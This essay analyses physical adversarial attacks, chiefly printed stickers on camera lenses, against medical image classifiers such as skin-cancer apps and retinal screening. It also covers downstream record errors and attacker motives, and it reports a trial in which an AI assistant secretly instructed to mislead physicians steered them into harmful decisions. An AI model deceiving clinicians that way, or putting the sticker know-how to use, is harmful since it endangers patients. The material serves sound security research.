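The nearest thing to a medical test is an attack by Oda and Takemoto on three phone apps that assess skin lesions, reported in *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025). They had no access to the apps' networks, so they computed stickers on their own surrogate networks and relied on the attack transferring to the apps.

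They trained eleven surrogates, from small phone models to two vision transformers, on 7,000 close-up photographs of skin lesions in seven classes. On 3,015 other photographs, the surrogates' accuracy ranged from 84.0% to 90.2%. For each surrogate, the computer arranged 25 simulated dots to cause as many errors as possible. It did not aim for a particular wrong label, because the apps sort lesions into different categories.

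Dots computed with ResNet-18 as the surrogate transferred best. They made the ten other networks mislabel 83.5% of the photographs on average, although the smaller transformer mislabelled only 44.3%. Patterns computed on MobileNetV3 caused errors on only 29.2% to 50.2% of the photographs. With randomly placed and coloured dots, the networks mislabelled between 15.3% and 25.4%, about as many as with no dots. Adding dots strengthened the attack up to about 25 dots, after which they increasingly overlapped and the best patterns lost some of their effect.

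The dots transferred much better than the faint noise that Hirano and colleagues tested. The dots are a stronger disturbance, and different networks may respond more similarly to broad patches of colour than to fine texture. The eleven surrogates also learned from the same photographs, an advantage that someone attacking a commercial product could not count on.

The errors were concentrated in one class. With the ResNet-18 dots, VGG-16 labelled 75.0% to 86.8% of the images in each of the other six classes as vascular lesions, which are usually harmless growths of small blood vessels. For EfficientNet-B1, the range was 75.0% to 94.6%. Oda and Takemoto suggest this happened because the class is rare. Only 43 of the 3,015 test images showed vascular lesions, so giving every image that label would make almost every answer wrong.

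This simulation is the best support so far for combining premise 1 with the limits of optics. One set of blurred dots, computed without access to the target, gave most images the same label. Nobody had chosen that label, and most patients would have been told that they did not have cancer.

### Three skin-cancer apps

Oda and Takemoto printed the patterns and stuck them on the cameras of two tablets. They displayed photographs of melanomas and benign moles on a monitor and held each tablet at a fixed distance while three apps assessed the pictures. DermoApp only classifies lesions as melanoma or not. SkiniveMD, which its developer aims at health professionals, covers more than 50 skin conditions, and Blemish Types has seven categories.

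The table gives the share of images each app got wrong, first without a sticker and then with the sticker computed on ResNet-18. The range in brackets covers all eleven stickers.

| App | Benign moles, no sticker | Benign moles, sticker | Melanomas, no sticker | Melanomas, sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermoApp (50 moles, 100 melanomas) | 8% | 6% (6–26%) | 33% | 83% (70–86%) |
| SkiniveMD (20 of each) | 25% | 25% (10–25%) | 60% | 85% (60–85%) |
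| Blemish Types (20 of each) | 15% | 10% (5–25%) | 15% | 60% (50–70%) |

The stickers mostly made the apps miss melanomas. Without a sticker, DermoApp recognised 67 of the 100 melanomas. With the sticker computed on ResNet-18, it missed 51 of those 67. DermoApp had correctly cleared 46 of the 50 benign moles, and the same sticker made it call one of those 46 a melanoma. The MobileNetV3 sticker caused the most false alarms, 11 of the 46. The other two apps can mislabel a benign mole as something other than cancer, so their error rates may overstate the false alarms.

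This is the reverse of the lens-patch scenario. A doctor who wanted to justify more procedures would have no use for these stickers, but someone who wanted to avoid paying for procedures might. Oda and Takemoto mention patients who manipulate a diagnosis to avoid the cost of seeing a specialist.

The result also makes it harder to say whether positive or normal labels are easier to produce. Koga and Takemoto had more success with positive labels, but the skin apps shifted towards harmless ones, possibly because the simulated patterns already favoured a harmless class. Nobody has reported a sticker designed to make one of these apps answer "melanoma", so the lack of positives shows only that an untargeted attack did not produce them.

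### How far the app results can be trusted

Oda and Takemoto tested random dots only in simulation. They give no results on the apps for a random-dot sticker or a plain film, so the physical test cannot separate the effect of the calculation from the effect of putting coloured spots in front of a camera. The spots themselves may be responsible. In simulation, patterns from the larger transformer, ViT-Base-16, fooled the other networks on only 44% of images, barely half the rate for ResNet-18. Yet the ViT-Base-16 sticker made DermoApp miss 86% of melanomas, more than any other sticker. If the calculation were the main cause, the patterns that transferred best in simulation should also have caused the most errors on the apps. Perhaps any coloured film hides some of the dark, uneven colouring that distinguishes a melanoma.

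The scoring rule may also have raised the error rates. The researchers tested each image up to three times and, for DermoApp and Blemish Types, counted an error if any attempt gave a wrong answer. It is unclear from the article whether they scored the runs without a sticker in the same way. If they did not, DermoApp might have had an independent 33% chance of missing a melanoma on each attempt. It would then miss the melanoma at least once in three attempts 70% of the time, even without a sticker, which is as high as the lowest rate in the experiment.

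This is close to the worst case, because repeated pictures of the same image on the same screen should mostly get the same answer. The better stickers still exceed it. For Blemish Types, three attempts would raise a 15% error rate to 39%, but all eleven stickers reached at least 50%. SkiniveMD's answers were so unstable that Oda and Takemoto used the most frequent answer instead, which avoids this bias.

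However, SkiniveMD was tested on too few images to show much. It got 12 of 20 melanomas wrong without a sticker and 17 wrong with the ResNet-18 sticker. Seven melanomas went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. If the sticker had no effect and changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The evidence for Blemish Types is stronger despite the equally small sample, because nine melanomas went from right to wrong and none went the other way. A split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 250 tries. Chance is not a plausible explanation for DermoApp's results, which cover 100 melanomas.

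Finally, the apps were tested on lesions shown on a monitor, not on real skin. A monitor has its own pixels, colours and glare, and the apps' accuracy on it differed from what their developers report: 75.3% on the monitor against a reported 96.8% for DermoApp, 57.5% against about 90% for SkiniveMD, and 85.0% against 70.5% for Blemish Types. The monitor did let the researchers show exactly the same lesions with and without a sticker, which would be difficult with patients. Oda and Takemoto acknowledge that a clinical test on real lesions is still needed.

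The experiment makes it very likely that something on the lens can change what a medical app reports, but it is much weaker evidence that an attacker can choose the change.

### Which medical devices have a lens to attack

A sticker needs an optical surface that someone can reach. In the table, "none known" means that no published test has come to light.

| Device | Exposed optical surface | Physical test |
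|---|---|---|
| Phone or tablet camera | Yes | Oda and Takemoto, with images on a monitor |
| Dermatoscope | Yes | None known |
| Fundus camera | Yes | None known |
| Endoscope | Yes, at the tip | None known |
| X-ray | No | Uncertain |
| CT | No | Uncertain |
| MRI | No | Uncertain |
| Ultrasound | No | Uncertain |

The four optical devices differ in ways that matter to an attacker. A dermatoscope is a lit magnifier for skin, and many models press a glass plate against the lesion. The plate lies almost exactly where the instrument focuses, so a mark on it would appear fairly sharp. This would preserve the mark's fine detail but also make it look printed on the patient. The photographs in the app study came from dermatoscopes, but the stickers were on the tablets that photographed those images on a monitor.

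A fundus camera is probably the easiest target, because its front lens is large and it stands in one place. An endoscope is probably the hardest, because its lens is a few millimetres across and a pattern on it would have to survive rinsing during the procedure and disinfection between patients. The pattern would also have to work on pictures taken from any angle, since the view changes constantly.

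X-ray machines, CT scanners, MRI scanners and ultrasound machines do not form images with a lens and visible light, so they have no lens on which to put a translucent sticker. Other physical tampering is conceivable. An object that absorbs X-rays would cast a shadow on the detector, and something stuck to the face of an ultrasound probe could block part of the sound. In CT, the computer builds each slice from measurements at many angles, so a fault at a fixed place on the detector typically appears as a ring rather than a copy of the mark. The blending formula does not describe these effects, which follow different physics.

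It is unclear whether anyone has tried such an attack. A conference poster, *Evaluation of the impact of physical adversarial attacks on deep learning models* (2022), concerns classifiers for COVID-19, which usually work from chest X-rays or CT scans, but it is unclear what was physical about its attacks. Digital attack methods, by contrast, are easy to apply to images from different kinds of device. *Stabilized Medical Image Attacks* (2021) presents a single method for fundus photographs, CT scans and endoscope video. A classifier for CT scans may therefore be as easy to fool digitally as one for retinal images and still not be vulnerable to a lens patch.

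### Fixed positions and differing cameras

Finlayson and colleagues (2018) argued that standardised photography makes physical attacks easier in medicine. Experiments on other subjects partly support this. Yuan and Zhang's *AdvScene* (2026) reconstructed real scenes in three dimensions to test how well a patch on an object works from different positions. A patch that worked from the view it was designed for often failed outside a narrow range of angles and distances. The usual shortcut, pasting the patch into flat pictures, could predict high success at close, slanting views where the real patch almost never worked.

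A lens sticker avoids most of this problem because it moves with the camera. It always faces the sensor at the same angle and appears in the same part of the frame, so a flat overlay simulates it more realistically than it would a patch on a street sign. Only the subject behind it changes, and in an eye clinic that is always a retina at about the same size.

Some variation remains even there. The optic disc, the bright spot where the nerve leaves the eye, is on opposite sides of the picture in left and right eyes, so a fixed dot covers different anatomy in each. Changing the aperture changes the size and darkness of the blur. The camera in the Danish practices sets zoom and flash automatically, which could alter how the sticker appears from one patient to the next.

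A patch can also fail when the camera changes, because each manufacturer's processor removes noise, corrects colours and adjusts brightness differently before saving a photograph. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024), Wei, Wang and colleagues photographed people carrying patches meant to hide them from a detection program. They took 20 pictures of each patch with each of two cameras and four phones. One well-known patch worked in 35% of the pictures from a Canon camera but in none from an iPhone. Another hid 44.5% of people in simulation, but worked in only 5% of pictures on one device and in none on the other five.

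Wei and colleagues then designed a patch while simulating many kinds of camera processing, and it succeeded in 90% to 100% of the pictures on every device. Their patches were in the scene and in focus, so these success rates do not apply to a lens sticker. The results do show that camera processing can defeat a pattern that works on a computer, and that an attacker who plans for it can largely overcome this. An attack can also be specific to one camera. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes one that fools a classifier behind one camera's processing but not the same classifier behind others.

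Standardisation probably helps the doctor in the 2018 scenario more than camera differences hurt, because the doctor has the target camera on the premises and can photograph test dots through it, much as Li and colleagues did with theirs. Someone who wanted one sticker to work at a hundred clinics would face all the variation that Wei and colleagues measured. An unknown classifier is a separate problem, and the camera doesn't help either person with it.

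### How visible the sticker is

Premise 3 requires that staff do not notice, and researchers disagree about how likely that is. Li and colleagues call their dots inconspicuous. They say the overlay is visible in every picture but that a person not looking for it would probably miss it or take it for dust. Oda and Takemoto likewise describe only subtle shifts in colour, though they had to photograph their examples with the tablet's ordinary camera program because most of the apps do not let users save pictures. He and colleagues, who promote scratches as the stealthier option, call the same kind of sticker conspicuous because it puts the same mark in every frame.

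These judgements are compatible, since one concerns a single picture and the other a series. Someone who sees one hazy retinal photograph may suspect a cataract, which also clouds the view, or a patient who moved, but has reason to suspect the camera if the same haze appears in the same corner for patient after patient. The operator in a clinic sees the whole series, though usually one picture at a time and while attending to the patient.

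How noticeable the sticker itself is depends on the camera. Oda and Takemoto point out that many people put protective film on their phone cameras, so a clear film there would not look odd. Fundus cameras do not customarily have such film, and He and colleagues note that a routine inspection would reveal an unfamiliar sheet on the lens.

None of the three studies reports asking independent viewers whether they noticed anything. Keeping to the dots that Li and colleagues judged acceptable limited their success, since adding more raised the success rate in simulation. Only a test on a fundus camera could show whether a sticker strong enough to make the software label most healthy retinas positive would still pass for dust, or would instead lead the software to return "ungradable".

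## What systematic mislabelling does to screening results and patient records

A patch on a lens would cause a systematic error, which shifts the scores of every image from a device in the same direction. Random errors, such as those caused by a blink, vary between photographs, so staff can reduce them by taking another picture. If a healthy eye has a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm on each photograph, independently of the others, only one healthy eye in a hundred will cause two in a row. With a patch on the lens, the second photograph would be wrong for the same reason as the first, and only a different camera would expose the error.

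Some false alarms repeat because of the patient rather than the camera. Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues tested a retinal classifier at a general practice in Western Australia in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (2018). Six of its 15 false alarms came from people with drusen, pale deposits in the retina that resemble a sign of diabetic damage. The classifier would probably mislabel those people's images in the same way whichever camera took them.

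A clinic's monthly count of positive labels can also rise because its patients have become sicker or because the company has set the threshold too low. In the first case the extra labels are correct. In the second, most of them are wrong, and they appear on every camera that feeds the classifier. A patch that added the same amount b to every score would have the same effect as lowering the threshold by b on one camera, because f(x) + b ≥ t is the same condition as f(x) ≥ t − b. Nobody could tell from that camera's labels alone whether the cause was a patch or a badly set threshold.

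Shifts of this kind have occurred by accident in breast screening. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial classifier on past mammograms. A software upgrade on the X-ray equipment roughly tripled the share of women the classifier would have recalled for more tests. At the threshold fixed in advance, it would have recalled about 48% of the women, and a recalibrated threshold cut this to 13%. With a separate threshold for each software version, the classifier would still have caught 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found, so the scores remained informative even though the upgrade had shifted them.

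*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a similar surprise with Google's mammography classifier, whose threshold needed recalibrating after a live trial at 12 sites. Recalibration is sensible when equipment has changed permanently, but it would be dangerous when the cause is a sticker, because a clinic that raised its threshold to compensate would start missing disease as soon as somebody cleaned the sticker off the lens.

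### One thousand patients

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, with a classifier whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. It flags 90 of the 100 ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. The table compares these results with those under three kinds of patch.

| | Flagged | Ill among the flagged | Cleared | Ill among the cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 180 | 90 (50%) | 820 | 10 (1.2%) |
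| Patch turns every label positive | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 0 | – |
| Patch turns half of the negative labels positive, at random | 590 | 95 (16%) | 410 | 5 (1.2%) |
| Patch turns every label negative | 0 | – | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |

Without a patch, a patient labelled positive has a 50% chance of being ill, compared with 10% for all patients screened. When a patch makes every label positive, that chance falls to 10%, so the label no longer helps identify who is ill. The classifier misses no one, but ill patients can still come to harm because they have to wait. If the local eye specialists can see 20 referrals a week in no particular order, they need 9 weeks to see the 180 patients referred without the patch and 50 weeks to see the 1,000 referred with it. The average wait for an ill patient grows from about 4.5 weeks to 25.

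If a patch hides disease, the screening programme sends home 100 ill people instead of 10. None of them is referred to a specialist who might discover the mistake, and early retinopathy causes no symptoms that would bring them back. The error can last until the next screening, a year or more later, which will also miss the disease if the patch is still there. The stickers on the skin-cancer apps pushed labels towards missed disease, the more dangerous kind of error.

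Serious disease is usually rarer than in this example. The Australian classifier flagged 17 of 193 patients, and only two of the 17 needed a specialist. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,051 patients at a hospital in Lodi, Italy. The software flagged 271 of them, and 25 of those, about one in eleven, had retinopathy that called for referral. With an all-positive patch, only one in 42 flagged patients would have had it. Specialists in such a programme are used to false alarms, since even with a clean lens, ten referrals in a row would include no serious case about 38% of the time.

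### Shifts that nobody intended

Surgeons often mark the skin with violet ink before they cut out a lesion. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe on photographs of 130 lesions, each taken with and without such ink. The ink reduced specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%, so the classifier wrongly flagged 58 of the 107 benign moles instead of 17. It also raised the score of the only one of the 23 melanomas that the classifier had missed, which increased sensitivity from 95.7% to 100%. At these rates, the clinic in the example would flag 588 people instead of 239.

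The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, so the ink had mostly raised the scores of benign and malignant lesions together, much as a fixed pattern does with a linear classifier. When the team cropped the pictures tightly around the lesions, specificity rose to 97.2%, well above its level without ink. Something else near the edges was presumably also causing false alarms.

Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink appeared more often on the melanomas in the training images, so the network learned to treat it as a sign of cancer. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *ICON decomposition* (2026) produced it deliberately by training a network on altered data in which a microscope artefact appeared with the label "MEL", the usual abbreviation for melanoma. The more heavily the data were altered, the more the network relied on the artefact.

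The ink experiment is the strongest accidental evidence for the lens-patch scenario, because only the mark changed and the labels moved in the direction the 2018 eye surgeon would want. However, the ink was on the skin and in focus, and it probably worked only because of a quirk in the training data. An attacker would have to find a comparable quirk in the target classifier that a blurred mark on the lens could exploit.

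Other shortcuts depend on where the image was made. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was recorded in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). More than 99.9% of the time, a network could identify which of these two an X-ray came from. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the source.

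A model can appear to diagnose pneumonia well largely by identifying the hospital an image came from. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, regardless of what the images showed, had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the combined set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. To test whether the network was relying on differences between the hospitals, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between them. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images.

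Zech and colleagues did not move the token from one X-ray to another, so they cannot say how many diagnoses it would have changed. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how a device affects a label. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound. The team had images of 295 people, about half of them with narrowed leg arteries, from two machines of the same model. Even after the researchers corrected the visible differences between the machines, a network could identify the machine perfectly.

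They then trained classifiers for the artery disease on sets of images in which illness and machine were correlated to varying degrees. A correlation of 0.5 means, for example, that three-quarters of the people scanned on one machine are ill and only a quarter of those scanned on the other, with equal numbers on each. A classifier trained at this level tended to label images from the first machine positive and images from the second negative. Its specificity differed by 50 percentage points between the two machines and its sensitivity by 31, though the sensitivity figure is less certain. When the correlation was complete, the classifier labelled images by machine alone, marking everyone scanned on one as ill and everyone scanned on the other as healthy.

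This is the same outcome as in the lens-patch scenario, but without a patch. However, a real study would hardly ever have complete correlation. The two machines were also different versions of the model, which may explain part of the effect. The artery disease was hard to recognise, with an AUC of about 0.77, and a classifier is more likely to rely on an easy shortcut when the task is hard. Balancing the training data removed any significant difference between the machines.

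Dirt on a retinal camera's lens is the closest accidental equivalent of a lens patch. Dust, fingerprints and saliva droplets from people talking over the lens cause some of the more common flaws in retinal pictures, according to the guide *Taking good retinal images for DR screening*. In the Australian practice, some of the false alarms came from dirty-lens reflections and uneven light at the rim of the picture, which the image-quality software had not fully caught. Kanagasingam and colleagues do not count the dirty-lens cases separately, but there can be nine at most.

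The software in Lodi has no "ungradable" result and labelled most poor pictures "suspected". With a product like this, an attacker might achieve part of the same effect with a smear of grease instead of a computed pattern. But a smear would be easier to see, and nobody has measured how many healthy patients would get a positive result because of it.

Specialists can mistake dust for disease too. Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues (2026), in *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, asked three senior retina specialists to mark every lesion in 51 photographs. Some of what they marked as microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of retinopathy, was dust on the camera lens. It was identifiable because the specks appeared at identical coordinates in different patients' photographs. The team found 1,767 such specks in 638 images from the public MESSIDOR collection,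 almost three per image.

A speck on the front of an ordinary lens would leave a wide, faint spot, so this dust probably lay near where the light in the optics was nearly in focus. Microaneurysms alone usually mean only mild disease. A few false microaneurysms should therefore not change the result of a classifier that reports "more than mild" retinopathy, but they may change the result of one that responds to any lesion.

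### Whether a clinician would overrule the label

Someone who opens a patched photograph can see evidence that the label is wrong but may not act on it, since recent experiments suggest that doctors are easily led by software. *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial in which 225 physicians from 42 countries worked through simulated cases from neurological intensive care. With an AI assistant secretly instructed to mislead them, they made the harmful choice at 49% of the decision points under study, compared with 2% with an honest assistant. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the misleading assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and experience gave no clear protection.

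Training may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given correct ones. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 111 medical students in which misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant benefit.

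The software in all three trials gave explanations or advice in words. A retinal classifier returns a word or two and gives no reasons, so it may well have less effect on someone looking at the picture. The closest evidence on pictures comes from Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues, who asked one senior and two junior specialists to correct lesion outlines that a network had drawn on 16 photographs. The specialists left more than 90% of the lesions unchanged. Some of those outlines were surely correct, since nobody had tampered with the network.

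Without the network's help, the other two specialists missed or rejected 38% of the lesions that one specialist marked, but all three largely agreed on how severe each patient's disease was. An ophthalmologist would therefore probably reject a label of moderate disease on a healthy retina, even if the image were somewhat hazy. A label of mild disease based on two or three specks would be harder to reject.

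Often no one who reads retinal photographs for a living checks the label in time. Family doctors in the Australian practice received the result by email as "disease" or "no disease", and in Lodi the diabetes specialist reads the software's alert during the visit and refers the patient. In the Australian study, an ophthalmologist also reviewed every picture and disagreed with 15 of the 17 positive labels. Kanagasingam and colleagues recommend such a review before any referral. It would prevent needless referrals caused by a patch that makes every label positive, but a review of positive labels alone would miss patients whose disease a patch had hidden. In the 2018 scenario, the eye doctor who could overrule the label is also the person who put the pattern on the lens.

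### Where the wrong label goes

Even if a specialist overrules the label, other records may already contain it. The table lists the main ones and what has to happen for a correction to reach them. No study seems to have followed a corrected screening result into claims, registries or training data, so the last three rows are inferences from how such data usually move.

| Copy of the label | How it gets there | When a correction reaches it |
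|---|---|---|
| Screening result | The classifier's server sends it to the health record | When the specialist's reading goes back to the clinic |
| Referral | The result triggers it | When the specialist sees the patient or cancels the visit |
| Problem list | A clinician or an automatic rule adds the diagnosis | When someone removes the entry |
| Later notes | Staff copy text from earlier ones | Only if someone edits each note |
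| Insurance claim | The clinic turns the diagnosis into a code | If the clinic sends a corrected claim |
| Disease registry | The registry draws data from records or claims | If it draws them again or accepts amendments |
| Training data | Software or staff take labels from old reports | If the developer rebuilds the data set and retrains |

The first step can work well. In the Australian practice, the ophthalmologist told the family doctor whenever the two readings differed. But *Healthcare provider attitudes towards the problem list in an electronic health record* describes how minor and inactive problems pile up on problem lists, the summaries of a patient's main conditions, partly because practitioners disagree about what belongs there.

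False entries may still be uncommon. *Accuracy of the electronic health record's problem list in describing multimorbidity* compared the problem lists of heart-failure patients in an emergency department with their full charts. For the ten most common conditions, specificity was between 96.7% and 100%, while sensitivity was as low as 28.6%, so omissions were far more common than false entries. However, this comparison would count a false diagnosis from a patched camera as correct, because the diagnosis would also be in the chart.

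A survey of 22,000 American patients, cited in *A Nordic Perspective on Patient Online Record Access*, found that one in five had noticed a mistake in their notes. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, patients described text that staff had copied from old notes and billing codes for conditions they did not have. Some practitioners fixed the problem quickly, and others ignored or mocked the complaint. In *Patient and caregiver perceptions of electronic health records interoperability in the NHS*, British focus group participants said that wrong information followed them from one provider to the next. A mislabelled retinal scan would be harder for patients to catch than a false record of a missed appointment, because few people can tell whether their own retina shows early disease.

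A later entry does not necessarily replace an earlier one. *Quality of Hospital Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data* found that 6.12% of visit records at one hospital stated that the patient had no history of diabetes, although an earlier record contained the diagnosis. Either entry could be wrong, and a computer that collects diagnoses may use whichever it finds.

After finding a patch on a camera, a clinic would have to trace everyone photographed since it was attached, and might not know when that was. If the patch had hidden disease, the clinic would have no false diagnosis to delete and would have to call the patients back and photograph them again.

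Registries have a standard way to allow for ordinary errors. If a share a of all labels is positive, the true share of ill people is

(a + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example without a patch, a is 0.18, and the formula gives the correct prevalence, 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.10. Suppose a registry pools ten clinics of equal size, and one of them has an all-positive patch. The share of positive labels rises to 0.262, and the formula gives about 0.20. The patch at one clinic roughly doubles the estimated prevalence for the whole region, because the registry still assumes that sensitivity and specificity are 90% everywhere. Applied to the patched clinic alone, the formula would give an impossible prevalence of 112.5%.

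The error may last longest in training data. To label the Mount Sinai X-rays, Zech and colleagues had people read 405 reports, then used software to extract labels from the rest. On a test set of 122 reports, the software identified 34 of the 41 that counted as positive for pneumonia and wrongly labelled 7 of the other 81 as positive. It did not use the images, so it could not detect errors in the reports. Developers of retinal classifiers often pay experts to grade the photographs again, which should remove most false positives from a patched camera. If a developer reused the old labels instead, every photograph with the mark would be labelled "disease", and the next classifier could learn the mark as a shortcut, as the skin classifier apparently did with violet ink. It might then flag healthy patients at any clinic whose lens had a similar smudge.

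## Who would have a reason to do it

Premise 5 requires that somebody gains from the wrong labels. To use a lens patch, that person must have access to the camera and benefit from the same error in every picture. Many people meet only one of these conditions.

| Who | Which wrong label pays | Access to the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor who earns a fee for each procedure | Positive | Direct, in the doctor's own practice |
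| Insurer | Usually negative | Hardly any |
| Sponsor of a drug trial | More disease before treatment, less after it | Through the clinics that run the trial |
| Saboteur | Either | Direct for staff, cleaners and technicians |
| Rival software company | Any error the customer notices | At most during a demonstration or service visit |

### Doctors, insurers and trial sponsors

A doctor paid per procedure earns more by doing more procedures. Finlayson and colleagues cited a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. To prevent this, an insurer might refuse to pay for removing a mole unless a classifier labelled it malignant. The doctor would then have a reason to want that label, and would own the camera on which a patch could be placed.

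A lens patch suits the dermatologist better than it suits a screening clinic. The clinic photographs everyone, so a patch that made every label positive would flood specialists with referrals. The dermatologist would send the insurer only pictures of moles he wanted to remove, and would want every one labelled positive. He could choose borderline moles, on which experts disagree, so that a human reviewer could hardly prove the label wrong. Finlayson and colleagues proposed choosing such cases when adding noise to image files, but it would work equally well with a patch.

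An insurer usually saves money when fewer patients qualify for treatment, but it cannot easily reach a clinic's cameras. The insurer in the 2018 paper therefore adds noise to the image files of mildly diseased retinas. An insurer that runs the classifier seems to have no need for the noise, because raising the threshold has the same effect as lowering every score. Some insurers may even want more disease recorded, because Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays private plans more for members with certain diagnoses.

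The sponsor of a drug trial has much more at stake. Finlayson and colleagues cited an estimate that the median cancer drug had brought in as much as $1.67 billion four years after approval. They imagined the FDA might one day require a classifier to measure tumours on chest scans, which would tempt sponsors to tamper with the images.

A pattern fixed to the scanner would be a poor way for a trial sponsor to exaggerate a treatment's effect. If the pattern adds b to every score, a patient whose score would have fallen from 0.7 before treatment to 0.5 after it goes from 0.7 + b to 0.5 + b, and the improvement is still 0.2. To change that difference, the sponsor would have to get the pattern attached between the two scans. In a randomised trial, untreated patients scanned on the same machine would then seem to improve as well. Chest tumours are also usually imaged with CT, which has no lens.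 Trials that measure their results on photographs of skin or retinas do involve a lens, but the same arithmetic applies.

A doctor might deceive an algorithm to help a patient rather than for profit. In their 2019 article, Finlayson and colleagues described a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller and types specially chosen phrases into the record to get past an insurer's risk-scoring program. That doctor would have little use for a universal patch, because it would change every patient's label.

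### Sabotage and rivalry

Finlayson thought it unlikely that anyone would use adversarial attacks to injure patients. In his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, he pointed out that pacemaker hacks had existed for more than a decade, but few people seemed motivated to carry them out. An employee with a grudge can disrupt a clinic more easily by smearing grease on the lens or unplugging the camera. A pattern that hides disease would do more harm, but it would do so slowly and to patients the employee doesn't know.

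A software company might gain if a clinic blamed a competitor's product for a run of false alarms. If the clinic were trying out both products on one camera, the pattern would have to fool the competitor's classifier but not the company's own. Hirano and colleagues found that such patterns transfer poorly between classifiers, which suggests that this is possible, but the company would probably need a copy of the competitor's classifier to compute the pattern. No company is known to have tried this.

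### The objections of 2019

Finlayson himself raised some of the strongest objections to the scenario. Asked whether adversarial attacks were the biggest concern about machine learning in health care, he answered "Nowhere close!" He worried more about overdiagnosis and about classifiers that are used on patients unlike those in their training data, rely on irrelevant clues or discriminate against some groups. Later experience supports that ranking. The mammography upgrade that de Vries and colleagues studied would have roughly tripled recalls without any attack.

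He still thought attacks were worth studying, because senior people at hospitals and insurers were investing heavily in machine learning and most of those he spoke to had never heard of adversarial examples. He wanted buyers to ask whether the people who send in the data have different interests from the people who run the program. He conceded that in many applications the answer may be no.

Finlayson also conceded that he could find no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers for approvals. Insurers were using machine learning mainly on billing codes, so the 2019 article dealt much more with codes than with cameras. He expected insurers to start using image classifiers once regulators had cleared more of them.

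### What payment software reads now

Insurers do now use image classifiers to help decide claims, but the known examples do not quite fit a lens patch.

| System | What it reads | What it decides | Picture taken through a lens? | Result affects payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental claim review | X-rays, gum measurements, dentist's notes | Whether the claim meets the plan's rules | No, for X-rays | Yes |
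| Autonomous retinal screening | Photographs of both retinas | Whether to refer the patient | Yes | Not the screening fee |
| Medicare's WISeR programme | Forms, visit notes, test and scan results | Whether a procedure probably qualifies for coverage | No, it relies on documents | Yes |

**Dental claims.** Wellpoint's *Provider FAQ* (2024) told dentists that the insurer would use Overjet's software, starting with crowns, to check X-rays, gum measurements and the dentist's written explanation against the rules of the patient's plan. The software automatically approves claims that meet an insurer's guidelines, according to Dentistry33's *Overjet launches the next evolution of Insurance Intelligence Platform*. Delta Dental of Michigan has used a different program since 2023 to screen claims and send those most likely to fail to human clinicians, according to the press release *Delta Dental of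 Michigan Clinicians Confirm NovoHealth Dental AI Achieves Exceptional Accuracy* on InsuranceNewsNet.

A dentist who wants to sell more crowns has a reason to make X-rays appear to show more damage, and has access to the machine that takes them. The review process would also help the dentist avoid detection. In automated dental review, an X-ray that shows enough damage can lead to payment without anyone looking at it, while unconvincing X-rays go to a clinician. In the Korean eye study, by contrast, a positive label brought in an ophthalmologist, who might notice something odd about the picture.

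New laws on AI in insurance claims mostly address excessive denials rather than false approvals. Twenty states introduced bills on AI in claim decisions in 2025, and at least Arizona and Maryland passed one, according to ADA News' *37 dental insurance reform laws passed in 2025* (2025). An Indiana law in force since July 2026 requires human review when an insurer reduces a payment on grounds of medical necessity (Dental Economics, *2026 dental insurance reforms*, 2026), so it would not catch a false approval.

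A dental X-ray involves no lens. Something stuck to the sensor would absorb X-rays and leave a light area in the image, which would look more like a filling than decay, since decay shows up dark. A computed pattern need not resemble decay to fool a classifier, but nobody is known to have tested one on a dental sensor. Dentists also take photographs and optical scans inside the mouth, and some insurers' software accepts these. This may be the closest current example of a dentist controlling the lens while software influences the payment.

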